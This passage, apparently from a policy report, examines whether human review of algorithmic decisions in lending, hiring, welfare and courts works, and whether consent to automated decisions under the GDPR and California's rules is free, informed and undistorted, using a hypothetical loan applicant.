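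A low override rate does not prove that officials are approving profiles without checking them, because a perfect system would need no overrides. But a short questionnaire is very unlikely to have profiled more than 99% of people correctly. Most of the officials who confirmed a wrong profile must have missed the error or decided not to act on it.

Officials elsewhere have done much better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of American child welfare workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward. The workers' judgment reduced it to 9%. In another study, workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though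 they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Judges have a worse record. After Kentucky began recommending bail terms based on a risk score, judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher terms more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Almog reports a study by Angelova and colleagues of a pretrial court in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. How often reviewers override an algorithm therefore does not show whether they review it well.

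Some judges beat the algorithm, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. A court or lender that could find such people could let them override the score and let the others follow it, but *Unequal Uncertainty* notes that nobody has worked out how to identify them in advance.

Agreement with a tool's recommendations also doesn't prove that the tool influenced the decision. *Man and machine* describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time. Many of them may have reached the same decision without it. According to Lee and colleagues, giving judges the same tool in a randomised trial had little overall effect on their decisions.

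Lee and colleagues avoided this difficulty with an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant's likelihood of admission from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see, so some applicants were shown with a higher score purely by chance.

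Showing officers an applicant's higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the officers had followed the scores, these applicants would have been admitted more often. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score to reject anyone automatically.

This is good evidence that professionals with a full file can think for themselves, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a true effect of about one percentage point, which the data don't rule out, would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers' decisions were right, since there is no agreed answer about who deserves a place.

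There is less evidence from recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions. But the child welfare studies show that human review sometimes works. It seems to work best where reviewers have information that the model lacks and time to use it.

### The candidates nobody looks at

British employers often reject applicants without human review or explicit consent. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026 after talks with over 30 employers, concludes that many of them are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the regulator called on businesses to review their use of automated hiring tools.

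The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, describes how employers typically had software score candidates, then showed the scores to a hiring manager, who chose who went through. Employers regarded this as a human decision, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who scored near the bottom.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A single recruitment round can therefore include solely automated rejections even when a human chose the successful candidates.

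The reason is mostly workload. The ICO's *Key findings* mentions a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, that would take 833 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. Employers often use such tools to save time on jobs that attract many applicants. They can save most of that time only by not looking closely at most applicants, nearly all of whom they will reject.

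Many employers had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions, but they did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good starting point. A few regularly checked their results for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair.

The ICO did not audit these employers or study what happened to applicants, so its findings show that review was often missing, but not how many good candidates lost a job as a result. The ICO now expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

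On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities will decide in the coming weeks whether to take part. Those that do will examine candidate screening tools and enforce both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access to information. Many of the cases will probably involve a reviewer who did very little, whereas the regulator in the Uber case found no reviewer. The new cases could therefore lead to the first detailed rulings on how much a recruiter must do.

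### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Because the policies are written as if people could, he argues, they can make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have to justify or abandon.

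The lender's figures illustrate his point. Its reviewers cut the day's errors only from 100 to 99. Their presence may still reassure customers and regulators, and so reduce the pressure on the lender to find out why its model refuses translators.

Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For example, an agency that wanted officials to correct a benefits model's mistakes would have to test whether they do, just as it would test the model.

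*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, draws a similar conclusion about the AI Act, the EU's artificial intelligence law, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and repeated use of it.

The evidence about human ability is less one-sided now than when Green wrote. The child welfare workers and admissions officers show that some people, in some jobs, don't simply follow the score. Legal tests of meaningful involvement also address part of his second point, because a decision that gets only a sham review still falls under Article 22. But those tests mostly concern whether a reviewer had the authority, knowledge and time to change the result, and a reviewer can have all three and still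 miss 80 of the 100 errors. Green's demand for evidence that review works is therefore stricter than the law, and it still stands even if he turns out to be too pessimistic about reviewers.

### Which improvements have evidence behind them

Supporters of prior review can accept much of this criticism and reply that the lender has designed its review badly.

The obvious improvement is to give each reviewer fewer cases. A careful decision takes 15 minutes, so examining each day's 600 refusals would take 150 hours and about 22 reviewers. It seems almost certain that reviewers would make better decisions in 15 minutes than in 50 seconds, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence. In the Beck experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers had allowed for other differences between them, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own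 pace, so more careful people may have worked more slowly. Extra time probably helps mainly when the reviewer has more to read.

Evidence from workplaces gives better support for providing reviewers with independent information. Admissions officers had essays that the models' scores did not fully capture, and letters that the models had never used. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills in which child protection workers made better decisions with an algorithm than without it. The algorithm used only the family's background, while the workers also had the details of the new report. They knew about this division, and their managers had trained them to use it. None of these studies randomly assigned extra information to reviewers, so the training or the workers' experience may explain part of the success. In Marta's case, the need for independent information is hard to dispute, because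 nobody can correct her refusal without seeing her tax returns or hearing about her clients.

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the score has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI. Almog cites a related experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in which people were significantly more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice if they received it before forming their own view. The pathologists who resisted most wrong advice had also made their own estimates first, though their task differed too much from reading mammograms to compare them directly with the radiologists.

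This method takes time because the reviewer has to decide the whole case instead of checking an answer. It can also make reviewers stick with their own wrong decisions when the model is right. The lender could limit both problems by asking for an independent judgment first and sending any disagreement to a second reviewer.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A note reading "high risk: irregular income" might therefore make Marta's refusal look more convincing, but if the note appeared next to her yearly tax totals, a reviewer could see at once what the model had missed.

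In the Beck experiment, reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also overturned more correct results. The lender has 19 correct results for every wrong one, so it should measure both effects before hiring reviewers for their scepticism.

A lender can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong refusals by mixing old files with known outcomes into their work, making sure that no real applicant is affected. If it plants 10 wrong refusals a day for 20 working days and the reviewers catch 40 of the 200, their true catch rate is probably between 15% and 25%. The lender also needs to plant correct refusals to learn how often reviewers overturn those.

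There is good evidence that planted errors measure reviewers' performance, since most of these experiments used them. None of the experiments tested whether planted errors also make reviewers more alert. The choice of errors also matters. If the lender plants only typing mistakes, it may find that its reviewers catch four out of five and conclude that they would have caught Marta's refusal too.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rate close to zero, as in Poland, is a strong warning sign, but a higher rate is only weak evidence of good review. The lender's reviewers in the first example overturned 39 results a day, and 19 of those changes made things worse. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance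 and possible biases. Such data is more useful than the override rate alone if the organisation knows which overrides were right.

The lender could also have its reviewers focus on the cases where the model is least certain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach. Its system passed 122 low-confidence questions to people. The AI had got 76 of them wrong, so the system was good at finding cases that needed help. But when people saw the AI's wrong answers, they adopted them more often than not. Sending doubtful cases to a person therefore works better if the person doesn't see the model's answer first.

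*Unequal Uncertainty* adds that in lending, the result depends on whether the loan officer overrides a refusal or an approval. Reversing a doubtful refusal may help an applicant from a group on which the model has little data, while reversing a doubtful approval may add discrimination that the model had avoided.

Suppose the lender picks the 100 refusals with the lowest model confidence, and reviewers spend 15 minutes on each without seeing the score. This takes 1,500 of the 1,680 minutes. If these include 30 of the 60 wrong refusals, and the reviewers overturn 24 of those along with 2 correct refusals, the day's errors fall from 100 to 78, compared with 99 after a quick look at every file.

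But the other 500 refusals would take effect without human involvement, and Marta's could be one of them, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Those refusals would be automated decisions under Article 22, so the lender would need explicit consent or another exception. Using the four reviewers this way corrects more errors than the alternative, but it does not count as prior review.

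## Whether consent to automation is meaningful

A lender that rejects some loan applications without human review may ask applicants for explicit consent, but most will click whatever button gets them to the end of the form. Whether that click should carry legal weight depends on three separate questions. An applicant's consent isn't free if she understands the model well but is afraid to refuse its use. It isn't informed if she has five other banks to choose from but misjudges how often the model is wrong. And the form's design has distorted her choice if she agrees because the "yes" button was green and the "no" button was grey.

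Researchers have studied these problems mostly in cookie banners and privacy policies, where people agree to tracking and seldom notice any consequence. People probably pay more attention when they apply for a loan, so some findings apply to loan decisions better than others.

### Who can afford to refuse

Recital 43 of the GDPR rules out consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, and gives public authorities as its main example. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) apply this to employment as well, because employees depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing even if nobody threatens them. The Board considers consent a problematic basis for using the data of "current or future employees", which includes job applicants. Employers can rely on it only in exceptional cases, when refusing has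 no adverse consequences. In the Board's example, a crew films in part of an office, and staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

Job applicants may not feel free to refuse automated screening, even when the alternative is human review. Suppose an employer with 10,000 applications promises that a recruiter will read the application of anyone who declines. An applicant may wonder whether the recruiter will resent the extra work or assume that she has something to hide, and she can't check. The employer has to prove that her consent was free, and it would struggle to show that no recruiter held a refusal against anyone.

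There is no such presumption for loans. The EDPB's (2024) opinion on online platforms that make users either accept tracking or pay a fee lists facts that can reveal an imbalance, including the company's market position, how much people rely on the service, and whether they see any realistic alternative. An applicant with a steady salary and offers from three banks can go elsewhere if a lender wants to automate its decision, but someone whom four lenders have already refused can't. Because both fill in the same form, the lender might get valid consent from one and not the other without knowing which. The safest course for the lender is to ensure that refusing automation doesn't harm any applicant.

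Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Facebook's terms, under which the company combined users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that dominance is "an important factor" in deciding whether users agreed freely, and the company has to prove that they did. The EDPB agrees with the Court's Advocate General that market power can matter below the level that competition law calls dominance, so the same concern can arise with a lender that doesn't dominate its market.

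### Making a loan conditional on consent

Article 7(4) of the GDPR requires anyone assessing whether consent is free to take "utmost account" of whether an organisation makes a contract, including one for a service, conditional on consent to a use of data that the contract doesn't need. Recital 43 presumes that such consent is not free. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If customers who refuse would lose their account or pay a higher fee, their consent is invalid.

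Suppose Marta's lender won't consider anyone who declines automation. If the automated decision is necessary for the loan contract, Article 7(4) doesn't apply, but the lender had no reason to ask for consent because it could have used the contract exception. If the decision isn't necessary, the consent is presumably invalid because the lender made it a condition of the loan. A take-it-or-leave-it consent form is therefore usually either unnecessary or invalid. Sensitive data complicates this, because a lender may need consent even when the decision does depend on the data. The applicant then can't rely on Article 7(4), but she must still be able to refuse without suffering for it.

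In the Meta case, the Court added that users must be free to refuse unnecessary processing without having to give up the service entirely. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Lawyers have argued about the fee wording ever since. The EDPB accepts that charging a fee is not unlawful in itself, but warns against making privacy "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy". It advises large platforms to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, which it treats as particularly important in judging whether users had a real choice.

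The European Commission also fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, because it found that the choice between consenting and paying was not genuine, according to Euronews (2026). Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, objects that the Court expressly allowed both consent to a dominant company and a paid alternative. He thinks the Commission probably relied on the EDPB's premise that a choice between only consenting and paying is inherently coercive, which lawyers still dispute. National courts have not ruled uniformly either. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2020 that the country's regulator could not ban "cookie walls" outright, and the regulator now asks in each case whether users have a fair alternative, Hogan Lovells reports.

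The Austrian newspaper Der Standard made readers either pay or consent to every use of their data, and argued that it couldn't let them accept some uses and refuse others. According to Euronews (2025), Austria's Federal Administrative Court upheld the regulator's decision that this broke the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific.

These cases all concern advertising, and none settles what a lender must offer someone who wants an employee to decide. But the principles give a reasonable idea of what offer would be sufficient.

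### An alternative that is slower, dearer or less likely to succeed

The EDPB regards two versions of a service as equivalent if they have essentially the same functions and any loss of quality follows directly from not using the data. A similar test works fairly well for delay, and the two-day wait on the lender's consent form would pass it. But an applicant whose rent is due on Friday may not be able to wait that long, which makes her consent doubtful even though the lender has done nothing wrong.

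Differences in price are harder to judge. If an officer costs the lender €40 an hour, a 15-minute decision costs €10, which a €10 fee would cover. Raising the interest rate by two percentage points instead would cost the borrower about €200 over a year on a €10,000 loan, which is twenty times as much and would surely be a penalty. Regulators might reject even the €10 fee, because the EDPB names "substantial extra costs" as a reason why consent is not free but does not say how much is substantial. For an applicant with no savings, the threshold could be lower than the lender thinks. The lender can avoid this problem by charging all applicants the same and spreading the cost among them. If 40 of the 2,000 daily applicants choose an employee, that adds 20 cents per application.

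The manual route could also give applicants a worse chance of success. The lender can't tell just by comparing approval rates, because people with irregular incomes are harder to approve and more likely to choose an employee. Instead, it can have its officers decide copies of files from applicants who chose the machine, without seeing the model's decisions. Suppose the model approves 1,400 of 2,000 applicants, or 70%, and careful officers would approve 1,420, or 71%. If the lender's officers approved only 50% of the same files, declining automation would lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan. The lender should correct the officers' standards before it tells anyone that the two routes are equal.

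### Whether people read what they agree to

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) collects studies on how few people read what they accept. Only one or two in every 1,000 online software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1%. By one estimate, reading every privacy disclosure an average person encounters in a year would take 76 days.

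Those documents are long and mostly about things that never happen to the reader. Marta is more likely to read the consent text proposed earlier for her lender than a software licence, because it has only about 100 words and appears when she is waiting for a decision that matters to her. But according to Solove, short and simple notices leave out what people need to know, while accurate ones are too complicated to follow. He has studied privacy for a quarter of a century, and writes on the TeachPrivacy blog that to judge the risks properly, even he would have to examine an organisation's algorithms and their training data and talk to its engineers, among other things.

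Requiring patients and borrowers to understand every detail of how a decision works may set the standard for consent too high. It is enough that they know what the decision could mean for them. In a 2020 case about a Romanian telephone company (C-61/19), the Court of Justice required information that lets a person "determine easily the consequences of any consent".

There is some direct evidence that ordinary people can learn how an automated decision works. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an online test of how well 199 people understood a university admissions algorithm. Participants who could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change understood the algorithm better than those who saw a fixed explanation, but they needed more time. Marta's lender could offer a similar tool to show her how the timing of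 her payments changes the result.

The experiment suggests that better explanations may not lead many people to choose differently, since participants who understood the algorithm better didn't trust it any more or less. This evidence is limited because participants had no university place at stake, and they learned how the algorithm weighed an application, which is different from knowing how often it gets people like them wrong.

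### Why an error rate is so hard to judge

Suppose the lender tells Marta, truthfully, that its model is wrong in 5% of cases. The 5% includes applicants who got loans they should have been refused, so she would be mistaken to take it as her own risk of being wrongly refused. Of the 1,420 people who deserve a loan, the model refuses 60, or about 4%.

The risk of being wrongly refused could be far higher for people like Marta. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants have irregular incomes, 70 of them deserve a loan, and half of the 60 wrong refusals fall on this group. The model then refuses 30 of the 70, or 43%, compared with 30 of the 1,350 other applicants who deserve a loan, or about 2%. A consent form that gives only the overall figure is accurate but badly misleads Marta about her own risk.

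She would also need to know how often the lender's officers are wrong. If they refused 45% of deserving applicants with irregular incomes, she would do slightly better with the machine, despite its poor record. Hardly any organisation publishes both error rates. Most lenders probably don't have them, since they can't count wrong refusals without testing a sample.

Marta can't learn her own odds of being wrongly refused from figures for a group, even good ones. The software might group her with freelancers who have just started, although she has worked for twelve years. The lender can't give her a personal figure either, because if it could reliably identify wrong refusals, it would already have corrected them.

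Consent to one decision is easier to defend than consent to a series, because the model may change after the customer agrees. If the lender decides within seconds, it uses the model Marta read about. But if she agrees to have software review her credit limit every month, the lender may retrain the model several times in a year, and could replace a version that treats irregular income mildly with one that treats it harshly. The EDPB's guidelines require new consent for a new purpose, but not clearly for a new model that serves the same purpose, although the new model may matter much more to the customer. Solove describes a related weakness of privacy policies, most of which let the organisation change its terms at any time, so that people in effect sign a blank cheque.

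### How the screen changes the answer

Defaults have one of the largest measured effects on whether people consent. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people whether researchers could contact them about future health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to take part, while 96% were included when they had to tick a box to stay out. Pre-ticked boxes no longer count as consent under the GDPR, but organisations have other ways to make one answer easier than the other.

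*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues, 2020) tested several cookie banner designs on 40 people browsing the web. Moving the refuse button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Giving people more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that small samples like this one are a common weakness of such experiments. It adds a second weakness, that participants have seen so many banners without a real choice that they press "accept" out of habit.

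An experiment described in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) shows how strong the habit of agreeing is. Participants visited eight news websites whose requests combined up to three tricks: a preselected answer, a more eye-catching button for agreeing, and a refusal hidden behind "Manage options". Most participants agreed to every request, including the one with no tricks. When the researchers made agreeing harder than refusing in a second experiment, more people refused. These results suggest that two equal buttons are not enough for meaningful consent, because a fair screen removes the organisation's influence over the choice but doesn't make people stop and think.

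The way an organisation counts silence can matter more than the buttons. *Senseful Consense* (2026) summarises a study of a banner on which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the request, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected them all and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. About a quarter of these visitors consented under the GDPR, but over 93% would count as consenting under a rule that treats silence as agreement.

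People who refuse often get asked again. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 Americans an identity theft protection plan. Acceptance was 11% on a neutral screen, 26% with a mildly manipulative version, and 42% with an aggressive version that showed several more screens to people who declined. It is unclear how much of the increase came from repetition alone, because the aggressive version used other tricks too. But the study is more relevant to lending than most cookie research because participants believed they would have to pay. Raising the price from $8.99 to $38.99 a month made no significant difference, which suggests that higher stakes don't reliably protect people from manipulative design.

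The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, makes the strongest claims about distortion. In a submission to the UK regulator, noyb (2024) puts the share of people who genuinely want personalised advertising at 3 to 10%, and argues that manipulative designs raise consent to 79% or even 90%, and to more than 99.9% when refusing costs money. These are an advocacy group's figures, and they vary: noyb's *Pay or Okay report* gives the share who want tracking as 0.16 to 7%. The gap between wanting tracking and consenting to it is large on either estimate, but it doesn't prove that everyone who consented without wanting tracking acted against their will. Somebody may dislike tracking and still sensibly prefer it to a fee of over £200 a year. Choices made when there is also a free option without tracking are better evidence, and according to noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025),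 people prefer that option.

Marta's lender can test its own form more easily by swapping the positions of the two buttons for a random half of applicants. If 2% choose an employee in one layout and 12% in the other, the layout determines whether about 1 applicant in 10, or up to 200 people a day, gives "explicit consent" to an automated decision.

### Solove's case that consent is mostly a fiction

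Solove combines these findings into a general argument. Consent makes legitimate what would otherwise be wrong, as when a homeowner's invitation turns a trespasser into a dinner guest, but only if the person consenting understood the choice, could weigh its risks, and acted without coercion or undue manipulation. He argues that these conditions are rarely met in privacy law. Many American laws treat a failure to opt out as agreement, though in his view it shows only inertia. European law at least requires an action, but a click doesn't show what the person understood.

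He doubts that better forms can solve this, because short notices mislead and long ones go unread. Thousands of organisations also ask for consent, often separately for each use, which makes people less likely to consider any one request. He calls this "consent fatigue", and no single organisation can fix it by designing a better form. Organisations that get enough people to click "agree" still gain power that hardly anyone meant to give them.

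But Solove would keep consent. Some people want to exchange their data for discounts, and he thinks respect for autonomy requires letting them choose, even in imperfect conditions. He proposes "murky consent", which would give an organisation only a weak licence that regulators could cancel. The organisation would also have duties to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risk. Under such rules, Marta's agreement would let the model decide on her loan, but it would not excuse a lender that knew the model refused far too many translators and did nothing about it.

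For automated decisions, this seems the most useful part of his argument, because the duties still help people who agreed without reading. The GDPR already imposes some of them. For example, the EDPB stresses that consent doesn't release an organisation from the principles of fairness and data minimisation. But "loyalty" is difficult to apply to a lender, which makes money from some borrowers' misfortunes. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk of a wrong refusal.

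Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, shares much of the criticism but thinks Solove gives up on real consent too early. American courts have developed tests for whether the terms of an online contract were reasonably conspicuous to the customer and whether the customer clearly agreed to them. In Sgouros v. TransUnion, a federal appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has noticed everything on the page, let alone text that needs scrolling. Elvy would use such tests for privacy consent too. She also objects to Solove's idea of demanding more rigorous consent only when the risks are higher, because it is unclear where high risk begins and because consent should be valid at every level of risk.

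Her tests are practical because courts can apply them to a consent screen without knowing what anyone was thinking. A lender that hid the word "automated" in its terms would fail them, but they wouldn't help an applicant who saw a clear notice and misjudged her odds.

### Rare, bounded and reversible choices

Supporters of consent have a good reply to the argument from scale. Solove limits his claims to everyday transactions such as using apps and browsing the web, where requests for consent arrive all day. Most people apply for a mortgage or other large loan only a few times in their lives. The choice also has clear limits if it covers one decision, one known set of data and no later use. If the applicant can have a refusal reconsidered, a mistake need not be permanent, though the next section considers how well that works and what withdrawing consent changes. And if an employee will decide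 on the same terms, the applicant can refuse automation without giving up the loan.

When all these conditions hold, refusing to honour her choice is hard to justify. A competent adult may prefer a machine for its speed or privacy, and may choose it without reading much. Solove cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who happily admits that he never reads the terms of consumer contracts because it isn't worth the time. That doesn't make Epstein incapable of running his own affairs. But people who skip the terms usually trust that they contain nothing outrageous, so the reply from autonomy works best alongside duties like those Solove proposes.

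The conditions also exclude many automated decisions. Closing a driver's account can do lasting damage before anyone reconsiders it, and automated decisions about shifts or pay are neither rare nor bounded. A job applicant may fill in fifty applications in a month, each with its own consent form, which comes close to the fatigue that Solove describes. Her choice is also hard to reverse, because the employer will probably have filled the job by the time she asks for a review.

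### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has relied on informed consent for decisions far more dangerous than taking out a loan, although patients often don't understand what they agree to. *Informed Consent* (Falagas, Korbila, Giannopoulou and colleagues, 2009) reviewed research on how much patients understood. Only 6 of the 21 studies that measured overall understanding of information about surgery found it adequate. Surgeons could rarely operate if poor understanding always made consent void.

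Such consent is accepted partly because doctors owe duties that don't depend on the patient's understanding. A surgeon who operates carelessly is liable even if the patient signed the form. The surgeon must also consider the particular patient. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose baby had a 9 to 10% risk of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, believing that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant, and any risk that the doctor should know this particular patient would find significant.

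An average error rate on a consent form wouldn't meet that standard, because Marta needs to know the risk to self-employed people and nobody talks to her before she chooses. Software could do better than a printed form here. She has already told the lender that she is self-employed, so the consent screen could show that the model refuses 43% of deserving applicants with incomes like hers, and suggest that she have an employee decide instead. The lender would need to have measured that figure and be willing to show it.

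Consent to automated decisions differs from consent to medical treatment in two ways. Doctors can usually draw on trials of a treatment, while a lender may be using a model it changed last week. A patient who declines surgery can usually keep the same doctor and discuss other options, but a job applicant who declines automated screening may never hear from the employer again. The medical comparison therefore supports accepting consent based on imperfect understanding where the professional remains responsible, but it gives much less support to accepting consent where the person couldn't safely refuse.

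### Four people who might consent

The answers below assume that the organisation uses a clear request and equal buttons. A poor form would make each case worse.

| Person | Is consent free? | Is it informed? | Is it undistorted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Rarely. She can't tell whether declining would hurt her chances, and the employer can hardly prove that it wouldn't. | Usually not. Few employers know how many good candidates their software rejects. | Doubtful. After dozens of applications, she will probably click whatever finishes the form. |
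| Loan applicant | Yes, if an employee will decide on the same terms after a short wait. Doubtful if she needs the money at once or other lenders have refused her. | Partly. She can understand which data counts, but needs error rates for people like her. | Probably, if the lender tests its layout and doesn't ask again after a refusal. |
| Patient renewing a prescription | Usually, if she can see a physician soon and afford it. A $4 renewal against a $39 visit puts this in doubt for poorer patients. | Partly. She can understand the process, but may not know that her health has changed in a way that makes the medicine unsafe. | Fairly likely on a neutral screen, though the habit of renewing may stop her from thinking about it. |
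| Platform driver | No. His income depends on the platform, and the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on closing his account whatever he agrees to. | Hardly. He would be agreeing in advance to decisions by models that the platform can change. | Unlikely. The platform can repeat its request every time he opens the app to start work. |

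## Whether people can get back to a human decision

Someone who agrees to automation without much thought loses little if she can easily get a human decision later. The GDPR gives her two rights that could help, and people often confuse them. She can withdraw her consent under Article 7(3), which stops later automated decisions that depend on it but leaves earlier ones in force. She can also request human review under Article 22(3), which reopens a decision that a machine has already made.

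Suppose a bank customer has agreed to let software reset her credit limit every month. In April it cuts the limit from €5,000 to €2,000. If she withdraws her consent in May, the software is not allowed to change the limit in June, but it stays at €2,000. If she only asks for a review, an employee may restore the limit to €5,000, but the software can cut it again a month later. To get her old limit back and stop the software from changing it, she has to both ask for a review and withdraw her consent.

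### A borrower who changes her mind

Marta applies for a loan and uses both rights within a week.

| Date | What Marta does | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She agrees that software alone may decide, and it refuses her within seconds. | Tell her, before she agrees, that she can withdraw her consent. |
| 3 March | She asks for a review and sends her tax returns. | Have an employee reconsider the refusal free of charge, and answer within a month. It can take up to two months longer if the request is complex. |
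| 5 March | She withdraws her consent. | Stop using software alone to decide about her, finish the review by hand, and erase any data it no longer has a legal ground to keep. |

The refusal of Marta's application stays in force during the review, because Article 22 doesn't suspend a decision under review and withdrawing consent doesn't make an earlier decision unlawful. Her application is open again only because she asked for the review. If she had withdrawn her consent before the decision, the lender could not have used the software to make it.

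A human review almost certainly continues after Marta withdraws her consent, though the GDPR doesn't directly address this. Article 22(3) gives the right to a review to anyone subject to an automated decision based on consent, and withdrawal doesn't change how the lender made the decision of 1 March. If the review ended, Marta would lose her right to it by using her right to withdraw. The employee may still refuse her, but not simply by following the model's score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that could amount to a second automated decision, made without her consent.

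Marta may also want to know why the model refused her. Sookman (2022), in *CPPA problems and criticisms*, points out that the GDPR recital mentioning an explanation is not binding, but since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling she can get an explanation under Article 15. That request has its own one-month response limit, so if she waits for the explanation before asking for a review, she could wait two months instead of one.

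Withdrawing consent also affects her data. Under Article 17, the lender must erase data it can lawfully hold only with her consent, but it can keep data it has another legal ground to hold, such as records it needs to defend a legal claim. It can usually also keep using her income and debts during the review, because she supplied them to get a loan. Sensitive data, such as bank statements that show payments to a clinic, is harder to keep using. Her explicit consent was probably the lender's only basis for using those statements, so if she withdraws it completely, the reviewer may be unable to use them either. The withdrawal page should therefore let her stop automated decisions while still allowing an employee to read her file. She would also be wise to wait until the review is over before asking for erasure.

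Because consent must be free, a lender that relies on it needs an employee to decide Marta's next application if she withdraws her consent, even though no article of the GDPR requires lenders to employ loan officers. A lender that relies on the contract exception can keep automating the decision, and Marta can reach a human only by asking for a review after a refusal.

For most consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right that doesn't depend on either exception. Whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review. She can do this even if an employee took part in the first decision, a right Article 22 does not guarantee in that case.

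### California's opt-out and appeal

California lets businesses automate decisions without asking for consent, but people can opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set the conditions, and businesses that already automate significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

The rules list lending among these decisions, but they would do little for Marta because California's privacy statute exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. A large landlord whose software accepts or rejects tenants is a better example of a business the rules would affect.

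The landlord must give an applicant a notice before or when it collects her data for this purpose. The notice has to name the specific decision, explain which kinds of data affect the software's output and how the landlord uses that output, and describe how the landlord will decide if she opts out. It may leave out trade secrets.

If the landlord deals with applicants online, the notice must also link to an opt-out form, with a title such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". A cookie banner is not enough. The landlord must offer at least one other way to opt out, and may not make the applicant create an account or pass a formal identity check to do so. If she opts out, the landlord must wait 12 months before asking her to accept automation again, and may not retaliate against her for refusing.

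If she opts out before the software processes her data, the landlord must not start processing it. If she opts out later, the landlord must stop as soon as feasible, within 15 business days at most, and tell its contractors to stop too. But as with withdrawing consent, opting out doesn't require the landlord to reconsider if the software has already rejected her.

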